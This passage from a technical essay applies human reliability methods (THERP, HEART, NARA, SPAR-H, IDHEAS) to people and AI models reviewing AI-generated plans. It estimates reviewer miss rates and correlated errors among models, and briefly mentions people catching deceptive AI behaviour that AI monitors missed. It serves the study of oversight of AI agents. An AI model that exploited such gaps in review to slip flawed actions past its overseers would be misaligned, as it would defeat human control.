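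Shared AI help doesn't always make people's errors more alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Novices who had AI help during training made more errors in common than those who had it while diagnosing. In the second experiment, AI help on earlier cases reduced the errors that novices had in common when they later worked without it. But that AI system estimated the probability of cancer, which is different from giving reasons for a plan it had written itself.

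Companies can at least stop one reviewer from influencing the next, but evidence from hospitals suggests that requiring two checks isn't enough to do this. Human Reliability's *checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) cites a study in which staff carried out over 90% of mandatory double checks but checked independently only about 1% of the time.

### An AI reviewer with the planner's blind spots

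A company might use another AI system as the second checker, but this helps less if that system makes the same mistakes as the planner. Researchers have measured how much AI systems' errors overlap, though mostly on questions and judgements with known answers.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items. For each item, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

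This correlation can be compared directly with THERP's levels of dependence. If two checkers have the same miss rate *N*, Yang and Park's equation gives the probability that both miss an error as *N*² + *aN*(1 − *N*). The correlation between their misses is the excess over *N*² divided by *N*(1 − *N*), which is *a*. Kohli's models had similar error rates, so a correlation of 0.39 puts a typical pair between moderate dependence (0.14) and high dependence (0.5). The 0.39 also happens to match the figure for the second inspection in Harris and Chaney's experiment.

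Kohli calculates that the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, two models with a correlation of 0.39 provide about as much as 1.4 independent ones. Human annotators of the same items were more independent of one another than the models were.

Other tests have found even more overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

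More capable models aren't necessarily more independent reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models that share characteristics.

Applying these results to plans requires a further inference. Many flaws are in a plan because the planner did not recognise them, and a reviewer built on a similar model may miss them for the same reason. Suppose the planner and the reviewer would each make a certain kind of error 5% of the time when writing a plan. If the reviewer's judgement were independent of the planner's, the reviewer would pass 5% of the planner's errors of that kind. With a dependence of 0.39, it would pass 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.05, or about 42%. The true figure for plan review could be higher or lower, and a reviewer told to look for faults may catch some that it would have made itself.

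A person may add more than another model would, because people and models miss partly different things. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people often noticed malicious intentions that the AI had missed in tests of deceptive behaviour. But like the later checkers in a nuclear plant, a person who knows that an AI reviewer has approved the plan has less reason to expect a flaw. By Whaley and Kelly's reasoning, that person needs information that neither the AI planner nor the AI reviewer used, such as a log showing which programs read the column that the plan would delete.

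## How HEART builds an error probability from task type and conditions

Unlike THERP, HEART has no table entry for checking a colleague's work, so an analyst must fit the checking to one of HEART's general task types and then adjust for conditions. Jeremy Williams outlined HEART in 1985, while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, Bell and Holroyd (2009) describe it as quick to apply and suitable for any industry. They also report that it did about as well as THERP when Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested both against known error rates.

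### From task type to probability

The analyst first chooses one of nine generic task types. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) reprints the full list.

| Type | Task | Nominal HEP | Bounds (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.97 |
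| B | Changing or restoring a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| C | Complex, needing a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| D | Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| E | Routine, well practised and rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.045 |
| F | Changing or restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008 to 0.007 |
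| G | Very familiar routine work by trained, motivated people with time to correct errors | 0.0004 | 0.00008 to 0.007 |
| H | Responding to system commands with help from an automated supervisor that interprets the system accurately | 0.00002 | 0.000006 to 0.0009 |
| M | Anything that fits none of the above | 0.03 | 0.008 to 0.11 |

Type H requires the automated interpretation to be accurate. Despite the resemblance, it does not fit someone reviewing an AI-generated plan alongside the AI's explanation, since the reviewer is there because the explanation may be wrong. An analyst who overlooked the accuracy requirement and chose Type H would start from an error probability 8,000 times lower than the one for a complex task.

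Next, the analyst lists the error-producing conditions that apply, from 38 in the original method. Each has a multiplier *E*, the most by which that condition can raise the HEP. The analyst then judges *P*, the proportion of the full effect that applies in this case, from 0 to 1. The HEP is

nominal HEP × [(*E*₁ − 1)*P*₁ + 1] × [(*E*₂ − 1)*P*₂ + 1] × …

with one bracket for each condition. A condition at full strength multiplies the HEP by *E*, and an absent one multiplies it by 1. If the result exceeds 1, the analyst enters 1.

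Bell and Holroyd work through a type F task. The operator is somewhat inexperienced (*E* = 3, *P* = 0.4), must use a technique opposite to the familiar one (*E* = 6, *P* = 1) and badly misjudges the risk (*E* = 4, *P* = 0.8). These conditions give multipliers of 1.8, 6 and 3.4, which together raise the HEP from 0.003 to 0.11, or about one error in nine attempts.

### Conditions that bear on review

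Several of the 38 conditions could apply to a person reviewing a plan. The multipliers below come from HEART, but the examples are interpretations, since Williams wrote the list long before anyone reviewed AI-generated plans.

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Possible example in plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with a rare or novel situation that may be important | 17 | The step changes a system the reviewer has never used |
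| Too little time to detect and correct errors | 11 | The plan must run before a deadline |
| Ambiguous performance standards | 5 | Nobody has defined what makes a step acceptable |
| Mismatch between perceived and real risk | 4 | The reviewer thinks a deletion can be undone |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 | The reviewer is the only safeguard |
| No variety of information for checking accuracy | 2.5 | The reviewer has only the AI's own account |
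| Little or no intrinsic meaning in the task | 1.4 | The reviewer approves steps all day without knowing their purpose |

Unfamiliarity can dominate the calculation. At full strength, it raises the HEP of a routine task from 0.02 to 0.34. For a complex task, a third of the full effect is enough to raise the HEP to 1.

HEART gives monotony very little weight. Highly repetitive work with a low mental workload multiplies the HEP by 1.1 in the first half-hour and 1.05 thereafter. This fits poorly with the inspection studies behind THERP, in which passive inspectors looking for rare defects did badly. HEART has no condition strong enough to represent reviewers who have stopped reading the steps.

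### One review, two task types

Suppose a reviewer has slightly too little time, underestimates the risk of a command, and must apply ambiguous approval standards. The analyst sets *P* at 0.1 for the time shortage, which gives a factor of 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2.0. Setting *P* at 0.4 for the underestimated risk gives 3 × 0.4 + 1 = 2.2, and setting it at 0.3 for the ambiguous standards gives 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2.

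| Conditions included | Complex task (type C) | Routine, low-skill task (type E) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Time shortage | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Time shortage and risk mismatch | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| All three | 1 (calculated value 1.55) | 0.19 |

With two conditions, HEART estimates that the reviewer will fail 70% of the time if the analyst calls the task complex and 9% of the time if the analyst calls it routine. The reviewer, the plan and the working conditions are the same in both cases. HEART's bounds don't cover this disagreement either. Multiplying the bounds by 4.4 gives 53% to 100% for the complex task and 3% to 20% for the routine one, so the ranges don't overlap.

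The routine label fits opening a step, reading it and clicking "approve", while the complex label may fit working out what the step will do to a billing program. An analyst who watches reviewers click quickly through a plan may reasonably call the work routine, and HEART will return a low HEP, although reviewers who hurry probably miss more. The task type has to describe what it takes to find the flaw. Catching a step that deletes the wrong year's orders would then need a different task type from catching one that breaks the billing program, even in the same plan.

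HEART's HEP also differs from a miss rate because it covers failure at the task as a whole, which for a reviewer includes false alarms. To get a miss rate, the analyst must define the task as finding a flaw that is present, and the HEP then excludes false alarms.

Analysts can also disagree on *P*. If one sets it at 0.1 for time shortage and another sets it at 0.3, the factor doubles from 2.0 to 4.0, and so does the HEP. Aghaei and colleagues object that HEART gives analysts no concrete help in choosing *P*, and they list more than ten attempts by other researchers to fix this, most of which use fuzzy logic to represent vague opinions.

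Sources differ on what *P* means. Bell and Holroyd treat it as the extent to which a condition affects the task. In a review for the US nuclear regulator, *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (2023), Baweja, Coles and colleagues describe it as essentially the likelihood that the condition exists. Both readings give the same multiplier for a single condition, because (*E* − 1)*P* + 1 is also the average multiplier when the condition is fully present on a share *P* of occasions and absent on the rest.

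The two meanings give different results once a calculated probability exceeds 1. If time is fully short on one review in ten, the HEP for a complex task in those reviews is 0.16 × 11 = 1.76, which the analyst must reduce to 1. If the risk mismatch is independently present in 40% of reviews, the average HEP across all reviews is 0.42 instead of 0.70. For the routine task, the HEP stays below 1 in every review, and both meanings give 0.09.

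HEART is more reliable when an analyst uses it to compare arrangements. In the two-condition example, removing the time shortage halves the HEP whether the task is complex or routine. Williams attached remedies to the error-producing conditions for this purpose, and the method's name includes "reduction" as well as "assessment".

### What the later literature changed

Williams and Julie Bell, of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, later checked HEART against three decades of research. For *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2016), they screened about 25,000 papers for experiments on the error-producing conditions. They accepted only studies that had at least ten participants per condition, used people representative of the working population and reported errors instead of reaction times. About 180 papers qualified. For each error-producing condition, they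 looked at how the results clustered and estimated the worst case.

They kept 32 of the 38 conditions with their original multipliers, including unfamiliarity, time shortage, ambiguous standards and a mismatch between perceived and real risk. They kept a condition if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to challenge it, so a multiplier they kept may have no new data behind it. For example, they kept the multiplier of 2.5 for a conflict between immediate and long-term objectives, although they say nobody has studied that condition systematically.

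They raised six multipliers and added two conditions.

| Condition | Original multiplier | Revised multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Inconsistent meaning of displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep |
| Unnecessary extra team members | 1.03 each | 1.2 each |
| Age, in recall, recognition and detection tasks | 1.02 | 1.16 for every ten years from 25 to 85 |
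| Distraction or interruption | none | 4 |
| Time of day | none | 2.4 |

Distraction matters most for plan review, because a person who approves steps between other jobs can be interrupted constantly. At half strength, it multiplies the HEP by 2.5. Time of day could matter for staff on call, because people are most reliable at about 4 p.m. and least at about 3 a.m.

Some of the revisions are based on narrow evidence. The new figure for extra team members comes from the two older studies behind the original figure and one recent study, in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test when another candidate was in the car. Applying the new figure to a second reviewer would be hard to justify.

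In the companion paper, *Evaluation and Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2018), Bell and Williams matched published experiments to HEART's task type descriptions and combined the error rates for each type.

| Type | Nominal HEP (1985) | Later literature | Bounds in later literature | Later studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.19 to 0.85 | 7 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.02 to 1.0 | 15 |
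| C | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.6 | 37 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 54 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 to 0.09 | 46 |
| F | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.00002 to 0.04 | 6 |
| G | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.0002 to 0.01 | 8 |
| H | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | none given | 2 |

The correlation between the original and later values is 0.98. Because the HEPs range from 0.00002 to 0.55, the correlation can be this high even when the values for individual types have large errors. The later value is five times the original for type G and a third of the original for type F.

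The error probabilities for the two task types in the plan review example held up very well, at 0.17 and 0.02, but their bounds did not. With the later bounds, the two-condition example gives 0.22 to 1 for the complex task and 0.02 to 0.40 for the routine one. The ranges now overlap, which is more believable, but the range for the routine task spans a factor of 18.

Two features of the study weaken this agreement as evidence. First, Bell and Williams classified the experiments separately and agreed in most cases, dropping two on which they could not agree. But Williams invented the task types, so their matching classifications are weak evidence of how consistently other analysts would classify a task. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors can reach very different HEPs for the same task. Second, much of the data comes from experiments, and Bell and Williams describe no correction for the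 large gap that Swain saw between laboratory and field error rates.

### NARA and its task types

HEART's general task descriptions fit some nuclear plant jobs badly. In 2004 Kirwan and colleagues published the Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), which keeps HEART's formula but replaces the general task types with recognisable plant jobs and uses more recent data. A NARA developer told Baweja and colleagues that the team used data from risk assessments of existing plants to identify which conditions mattered. The NARA team reduced HEART's 38 conditions to 18, and about 30 British analysts agreed that the rest were only of academic interest.

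Di Bona, Falcone and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Model to Evaluate Human Error Probability*, list thirteen NARA task types. These six are the most useful for comparison with plan review:

| NARA task type | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|
| Simple response to a key alarm, with clear indications | 0.0004 |
| Setting system status under strictly controlled procedures | 0.0007 |
| Judging which procedure applies, in a situation covered by training | 0.01 |
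| Routine check of plant status | 0.03 |
| Carrying out analysis | 0.03 |
| Identifying a situation from a complex pattern of alarms | 0.2 |

NARA's value for a routine check, 0.03, is less than a third of THERP's 0.10 for routine checking with written materials, but NARA's value is for checking the state of the plant, while THERP's is for checking a colleague's work that the checker expects to be right. None of NARA's thirteen task types covers checking another person's work, so NARA does not replace THERP's figure.

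NARA assigns much higher error probabilities to tasks that require interpretation. Responding to a clear alarm and making sense of a complex pattern of alarms both start with a person looking at a panel, but the second HEP is 500 times the first. For plan review, an analyst might treat finding a wrong date as a routine check (0.03) and finding a hidden effect on another program as reading a complex pattern (0.2). The ratio is about seven, close to HEART's eightfold gap between complex and routine tasks. NARA's task types are more specific than HEART's, but that doesn't help with plan review, which is not among them.

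Like HEART, NARA has no conditions that reduce an HEP below its nominal value. The developers tried for a couple of years to give credit for favourable circumstances but found no consistent effect. They called it the "John Wayne effect" and decided that a risk assessment could not count on it because the exceptional operator might not be on shift. An analyst therefore can't use either method to show that a well-designed review screen lowers a reviewer's error probability below the nominal value.

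### Whether conditions multiply

HEART's formula assumes that each condition multiplies the HEP by the same amount regardless of the other conditions. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers and researchers of HRA methods and found that those whose methods use multiplication chose it largely by convention. Some also liked that multiplication gives higher, more cautious HEPs. All but one believed that conditions interact, but they had found no simple way to model the interactions.

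The most obvious problem is double counting, because some conditions are already implicit in the task descriptions, as Bell and Holroyd point out. Type A is unfamiliar and done at speed, so adding HEART's multipliers for unfamiliarity and time shortage would count both twice. The routine version of the plan review example may have the same problem. Type E describes a rapid task, and if its 0.02 already includes the effect of haste, the factor of 2.0 for time shortage should be removed, which lowers the HEP from 0.09 to 0.04.

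Conditions can also overlap. Di Bona and colleagues reprint correlations that Boring proposed between performance shaping factors, including 0.50 between available time and stress and 0.38 between available time and complexity. An analyst who lists both time shortage and stress may be counting one problem twice.

If the conditions really are distinct, however, the formula underestimates the error probability when they tend to occur together. Suppose *P* is the share of reviews in which a condition is fully present, so that time is short in 10% of reviews and the reviewer misjudges the risk in 40%. If the two conditions are independent, the average multiplier is 4.4, as before. It rises to 6.2 if time is short only when the reviewer also misjudges the risk, and falls to 3.2 if the two never coincide. The HEP for the routine task could therefore be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.12.

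Most of the experiments that Baweja and colleagues reviewed, such as work on heat and noise, suggest that the effects of two simultaneous conditions add. If one condition doubles the HEP and another triples it, the first adds one times the nominal value and the second adds two, so the total is four times the nominal value instead of the six that multiplying would give. Few of the studies tested more than two conditions together.

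HEART's developer told Baweja and colleagues that there was no evidence that the combined effect of conditions exceeds the sum of their separate effects, and that some conditions can cancel out, as when noise offsets a lack of sleep. But NARA's developer had seen some data in which the combined effect did exceed the sum. Groth's *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* uses factor analysis to look for combinations of factors that together raise the probability of error beyond the effect of the factors acting alone.

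The HEART developer's point counts against HEART's own formula. If two conditions have factors *a* and *b*, both above 1, multiplying them always gives more than adding their increases to 1, and the excess is (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1). In the plan review example, the excess is 1.0 × 1.2 = 1.2, the difference between 4.4 and 3.2. HEART is additive only in the logarithms of the factors, although Bell and Williams call it an "additive factors method".

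Multiplication can also produce values above 1, which HEART's developer regarded as a sign of a serious problem in the task. That may be true, but once the HEP reaches 1, the analyst can no longer tell a bad arrangement from a worse one. One remedy is to multiply the odds of error (the probability of failing divided by the probability of succeeding) instead, which keeps the resulting probability below 1. SPAR-H has an optional correction that does this.

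| How the conditions combine | Complex, two conditions | Complex, three conditions | Routine, two conditions | Routine, three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply probabilities (HEART) | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Add the increases | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Multiply the odds | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The rules differ most for the routine task with three conditions, where HEART's HEP is about 2.2 times the additive one. Under any single rule, changing the task from routine to complex multiplies the HEP by four to eight. An analyst estimating a reviewer's HEP would gain more from settling the task type than how the conditions combine.

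## How SPAR-H and IDHEAS rate diagnosis and judgement

In HEART, the analyst's biggest decision is whether to call a whole job routine or complex. Two later methods used by the US nuclear regulator divide the job into parts. SPAR-H, the simplified method built on THERP, separates diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) from action (carrying out a step already decided on). IDHEAS, the regulator's current method, divides diagnosis further. Reviewing an AI-generated plan is nearly all diagnosis, since the only action is clicking to approve or reject a step.

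### Why diagnosis has its own error rate

At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators made the accident worse because they misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Boring and Gertman describe how a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape while its indicator lights failed to show its true position. The operators had learned to worry about overfilling part of the cooling system, so they deliberately shut off the emergency water supply, and the core partly melted.

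SPAR-H assigns a nominal human error probability (HEP) of 0.01 to diagnosis and 0.001 to action. Under NRC guidance, the analyst classifies the task as diagnosis, action or both, rates the performance shaping factors, calculates the HEP, adjusts it for dependence and applies a minimum value. If a task involves both, the analyst adds the two HEPs. For a reviewer who judges a step and then clicks a button, the nominal total is 0.011, about 91% of which comes from diagnosis.

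SPAR-H's nominal value for diagnosis, 0.01, is low for plan review. THERP gives 0.10 for routine checking with written materials, and HEART gives 0.16 for a complex task. The SPAR-H value is for a trained reactor operator in ordinary conditions, so an estimate for a plan reviewer depends mostly on the adjustments.

Those adjustments come from eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. According to Boring and Blackman, most factors have multipliers for nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and some also have them for better-than-nominal performance. An analyst can therefore give credit for a well-designed review screen, which HEART and NARA don't allow. Boring and Blackman traced many of the multipliers to THERP and the rest to expert judgement, so agreement between a SPAR-H estimate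 and a THERP estimate is weak evidence that either is right.

### A case with three bad conditions

Suppose a reviewer has to judge a step that removes a database column. Many programs use the database, the reviewer is new to it, and the company has no settled way of handing over or questioning plans. SPAR-H rates these conditions as high complexity (×5), low experience (×10) and poor work processes (×2). Together they multiply the HEP by 100, from 0.01 to 1.0.

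That would mean that every such reviewer fails every time, which is hard to believe. When three or more factors are negative, SPAR-H replaces simple multiplication with a correction. If *N* is the nominal HEP and *C* is the product of the multipliers, then

HEP = *N* × *C* / [*N* × (*C* − 1) + 1]

Here the numerator is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the denominator is 0.01 × 99 + 1 = 1.99, so the HEP is about 0.50. The formula multiplies the odds of error by *C*, so the result stays below 1.

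The rule for when to apply the correction produces some odd results.

| Negative factors | Product of multipliers | Calculation | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×5 and ×10 | 50 | Simple multiplication | 0.50 |
| ×5, ×10 and ×2 | 100 | Corrected | 0.50 |
| ×10 and ×10 | 100 | Simple multiplication | 1.00 |
| ×10, ×10 and ×2 | 200 | Corrected | 0.67 |

In the column example, poor work processes add almost nothing to the estimate, because counting them also triggers the correction. When two conditions each multiply the error probability by 10, adding a third bad condition lowers the estimate. Applying the correction in every case would remove this problem. Complexity and inexperience alone would then give 0.34, and poor work processes would raise the estimate to 0.50.

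The estimate is also very sensitive to individual ratings. If the analyst decides that the reviewer has enough experience, the product of the multipliers falls from 100 to 10. Only two factors are then negative, so simple multiplication applies and the HEP is 0.10. An analyst could defend either rating for an engineer who knows databases well but has never worked on this one.

### Five functions in place of two

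IDHEAS began when the NRC's commissioners asked for either a single HRA model or guidance on when to use each model. NRC staff use the version in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) to assess events and plant conditions. The NRC intends it for any engineered system in which people have a role, but lists only nuclear applications.

The analyst first identifies the critical tasks, meaning those whose failure would make the whole action fail, and then decides which of five cognitive functions each task needs. Failure of any needed function is called a "cognitive failure mode" and causes the task to fail. The review examples below are interpretations.

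| Function | What the person does | Example in plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notices cues and gathers information by reading, checking or comparing | Sees that a step deletes the 2023 orders when the user asked for 2022 |
| Understanding | Combines information with existing knowledge to diagnose or predict | Realises that removing a column will break the billing program |
| Decisionmaking | Makes a go/no-go decision, chooses between options or evaluates a plan | Decides whether the step should run |
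| Action execution | Carries out the decision | Clicks "reject" |
| Interteam coordination | Communicates and works with other teams | Asks the billing team whether it uses the column |

Checking information belongs to detection, and evaluating a plan belongs to decisionmaking. One listed part of decisionmaking is to "simulate or evaluate the decision or plan", which sounds like plan review.

An analyst who stopped there would leave out much of the risk. Each failure mode after detection assumes that the earlier functions succeeded. In a pure failure of decisionmaking, the reviewer knows that the billing program will break and approves the step anyway. A reviewer who never realises that it will break has failed at understanding. Failures of understanding are probably more common when flaws are hidden, so the analysis of a plan review needs at least three failure modes (detection, understanding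 and decisionmaking) and a fourth for the click.

An earlier version of IDHEAS divided failures more finely. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) includes separate failure modes for discounting critical data and for ending the search for data too early. Both would fit plan review well, since a reviewer might dismiss a warning in a log, or check one program that uses a column and not look for others. But a panel of experts estimated the probabilities of these failures for trained control room crews responding to plant disturbances.

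### From failure modes to a probability

IDHEAS-ECA has 20 performance shaping factors, and three of them set the base HEP for each failure mode. These are the availability and reliability of information, familiarity with the scenario, and task complexity. If their separate error probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the base HEP is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

The other 17 factors, such as interruptions, training and the design of displays, have weights. A weight is the error rate with a bad condition present divided by the error rate without it. The HEP for the failure mode is

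base HEP × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …] / *R*

where *R* is a recovery factor, normally 1. Unlike HEART, the method adds the increases from different conditions, as most of the experiments that Baweja and colleagues reviewed would suggest. A favourable condition can cancel a harmful one, but the method has no weights below 1.

Suppose the three base probabilities for the understanding failure in the column example are 0.05 for poor information, 0.03 for unfamiliarity and 0.02 for complexity. These numbers are invented. The base HEP is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 0.097. If interruptions have a weight of 2 and a confusing display has a weight of 3, the bracket equals 1 + (2 − 1) + (3 − 1), or 4, and the HEP rises to 0.39. Multiplying the weights together would give an HEP of 0.58.

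The analyst then combines the failure modes. With adjusted HEPs of 0.02 for detection, 0.39 for understanding, 0.05 for decisionmaking and 0.001 for the click, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.98 × 0.61 × 0.95 × 0.999 = 0.43

Failures of understanding contribute most of this total. Perfect detection would lower it only to 0.42, so highlighting every changed line would hardly help with this flaw. Listing the programs that read the column could help much more.

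### Adding failure from lack of time

The 0.43 assumes that the reviewer has enough time. IDHEAS-ECA calculates separately the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, treating both as uncertain. If a careful review takes four minutes on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one minute, and the reviewer always has exactly five minutes, that probability is about 0.16. The overall HEP is

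1 − (1 − 0.43)(1 − 0.16) = 0.52

The analyst accounts for feeling rushed separately from lack of time, by entering time pressure as one of the 17 weighted factors. The time calculation assumes that people work at a normal pace. A reviewer who has plenty of time but believes there is very little can therefore have a higher HEP, even though lack of time adds nothing to it.

For plan review, the 0.16 belongs in the miss rate only if a step can go ahead when time runs out, either because the software approves it automatically or because the reviewer gives up and clicks "approve". If the plan waits instead, the result is a delay. In a reactor, failing to act in time is usually itself a failure.

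### Checking is already in the numbers

THERP's checking table gives analysts a rate at which a second person misses errors. IDHEAS-ECA has no equivalent, but its recovery factor *R* comes closest. Dividing an error probability by *R* implies that a share 1/*R* of the errors goes uncorrected, so THERP's miss rate of 0.10 would correspond to an *R* of 10. The NRC gives no reference values for *R* because it considers recovery too dependent on the situation, and it warns analysts not to apply a generic number.

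Before giving any credit for recovery, the analyst must establish four things:

- The person can go back and redo the failed task.
- Something will reveal the error.
- Someone is responsible for watching for that sign.
- The sign will appear early enough to act on.

A flawed step that a plan reviewer misses often fails one of these tests. If the billing program reads the column only once a month, the error may stay hidden for weeks, and by then the company may have overwritten the backup. Even where recovery is feasible, the NRC cautions that no opportunity to correct an error is truly independent of the error.

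The base HEPs and weights also include much of the benefit of checking. They come from data on people who checked their own work or had colleagues check it, and the lowest HEPs represent what a team with peer checking and supervision can achieve. If an analyst uses one of these HEPs for a plan reviewer and then divides it by 10 because a colleague will also review the plan, the analyst may be counting the benefit of the colleague's check twice. The published values may already be too low for a person who reviews plans alone.

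### The data collection behind IDHEAS

The base HEPs and weights in IDHEAS-ECA come from human error data that Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra compiled in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. They did so because many older methods lacked strong supporting data. They write that the resulting uncertainties were sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

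The collection includes records and simulator results from nuclear plants, operational data from other industries, published experiments, and expert estimates of HEPs for nuclear tasks. It also has looser evidence, such as rankings of the causes of errors. Xing and colleagues sorted all this into 27 tables.

| Tables | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The three factors that set the base HEP |
| 4 to 20 | The 17 weighted factors |
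| 21 | The lowest HEPs, for people working in the best conditions |
| 22 | Combined effects of several factors |
| 23 and 24 | Time needed to complete a task |
| 25 | Dependence between actions |
| 26 | Recovery from errors |
| 27 | Situations in which a high percentage of people failed |

Evidence on detection is spread across the tables for individual factors, and the table of lowest HEPs gives the minimum for each failure mode. Xing and colleagues estimated the minimum for detection from a set of observed error rates. It describes people at their best, so it would be a poor starting point for estimating the error rate of someone who approves plans between meetings.

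The recovery table records cases and data on how people corrected errors, but the NRC left *R* to the analyst's judgement in the 2022 method. These records therefore did not lead to a standard miss rate for checkers.

The table of high failure rates is mainly a warning, to help analysts recognise the main causes of failure when they meet similar conditions elsewhere. Xing and colleagues chose its entries because many people had failed, so their average would not be the failure rate for difficult tasks in general. A plan reviewer who faces the same conditions deserves closer study, but the HEP may differ.

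Turning such varied material into HEPs took further judgement. Some studies measured several influences at once, and Xing and colleagues had to separate them before using the results. They then checked whether the estimated HEPs were reasonable and calibrated them. In *InSight-R*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) object that the data remain sparse for most of the five functions, and that analysts using IDHEAS-ECA still rely on expert judgement to identify failures and rate conditions. Data can be sparse even in a large collection, because every combination of function and condition needs its own evidence.

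In 2022 the NRC planned further reports on the data, dependence, time and recovery. By 2024 an NRC working group had found that analysts needed better guidance on cognitive error probabilities, and the staff had begun work on a desktop guide. Better guidance may make analysts more consistent, but observations of people judging plans would still be missing.

### Simulating operators with language models

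Some researchers hope to fill such gaps by having language models play the operators. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) simulated the control room crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They gave three AI agents the roles of people who had been there, one each with high, medium and low authority. The agents read a shared conversation and replied in turn while the program updated the state of the plant to match the historical timeline.

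In the Three Mile Island simulation, the crew took 134.8 minutes to abandon its mistaken view of the reactor, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident. Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the simulated behaviour looked historically plausible, and it passed this check 43.5% of the time for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl.

The close match on delay is much less impressive than it looks. A moderator agent checked for behaviour that departed from the history, including recoveries that came too easily, and sent hidden instructions to the agent concerned before the next round. Steering a crew away from early recovery naturally makes it recover late. The role descriptions also told the agents how readily to challenge or defer to authority, which partly produced the deference they showed. Both accidents are also famous enough that the underlying model's training data probably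 included accounts of them.

The experiment shows that language models can act out a crew's conversation and that software can extract measures from it, such as how often a junior operator's concern goes unspoken. Those measures might help an analyst think of ways a team could fail, but they do not give an HEP. Xiao and colleagues simulated two crews already known to have failed and no comparable set of crews who met similar trouble and diagnosed it correctly, so there is no count of opportunities by which to divide the number of errors.

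Simulated plan reviewers could also agree closely with one another and still miss different flaws than people do. In Kohli's test of nine models, the models' errors overlapped more than those of human annotators did. Before relying on the simulated reviewers' miss rate, a researcher would have to give people and models the same flawed plans, without a moderator who knows the answers, and compare which flaws each group missed.

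## How well the estimates match observed errors

Many of the numbers in THERP, HEART, SPAR-H and IDHEAS depend partly on judgement, so users need to know how they compare with errors people have actually made. A method is accurate if its estimates match observed error rates, and consistent if two analysts who apply it to the same task get similar numbers. A method can be consistent without being accurate. For example, everyone who looks up routine checking with written materials in THERP's 1980 table will find 0.10, but that value began as a judgement in 1975.

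### Kirwan's test of three methods

Barry Kirwan and colleagues published a large test of accuracy in 1997. They asked 30 practitioners to estimate the HEPs of the same 30 tasks, for which the true values were known but the practitioners had not seen them. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a proprietary method for quick screening in the nuclear industry. Bell and Holroyd report that the estimates correlated significantly with the true values for all three methods and that no method outperformed the others. Kirwan and colleagues also found that practitioners could use each method more consistently.

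*Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, a paper that applies HEART to drug labels, reports more of the results. Precision, the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, generally ranged from 60% to 87% and averaged 72%. The average practitioner was therefore off by more than a factor of ten on about eight of the 30 tasks. The best precision for HEART was about 77%.

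Estimates from 23 of the 30 practitioners correlated significantly with the true values. With 30 tasks, a correlation of about 0.36 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the other seven fell short of a fairly low threshold. Someone who hires one analyst for one estimate can't easily tell which group that analyst belongs to.

A test like this needs tasks with known error rates, and these are probably mostly tasks that people do often and whose errors are easy to count. Judging whether a database change will break another program is harder to score, so precision for plan review could be lower than 72%.

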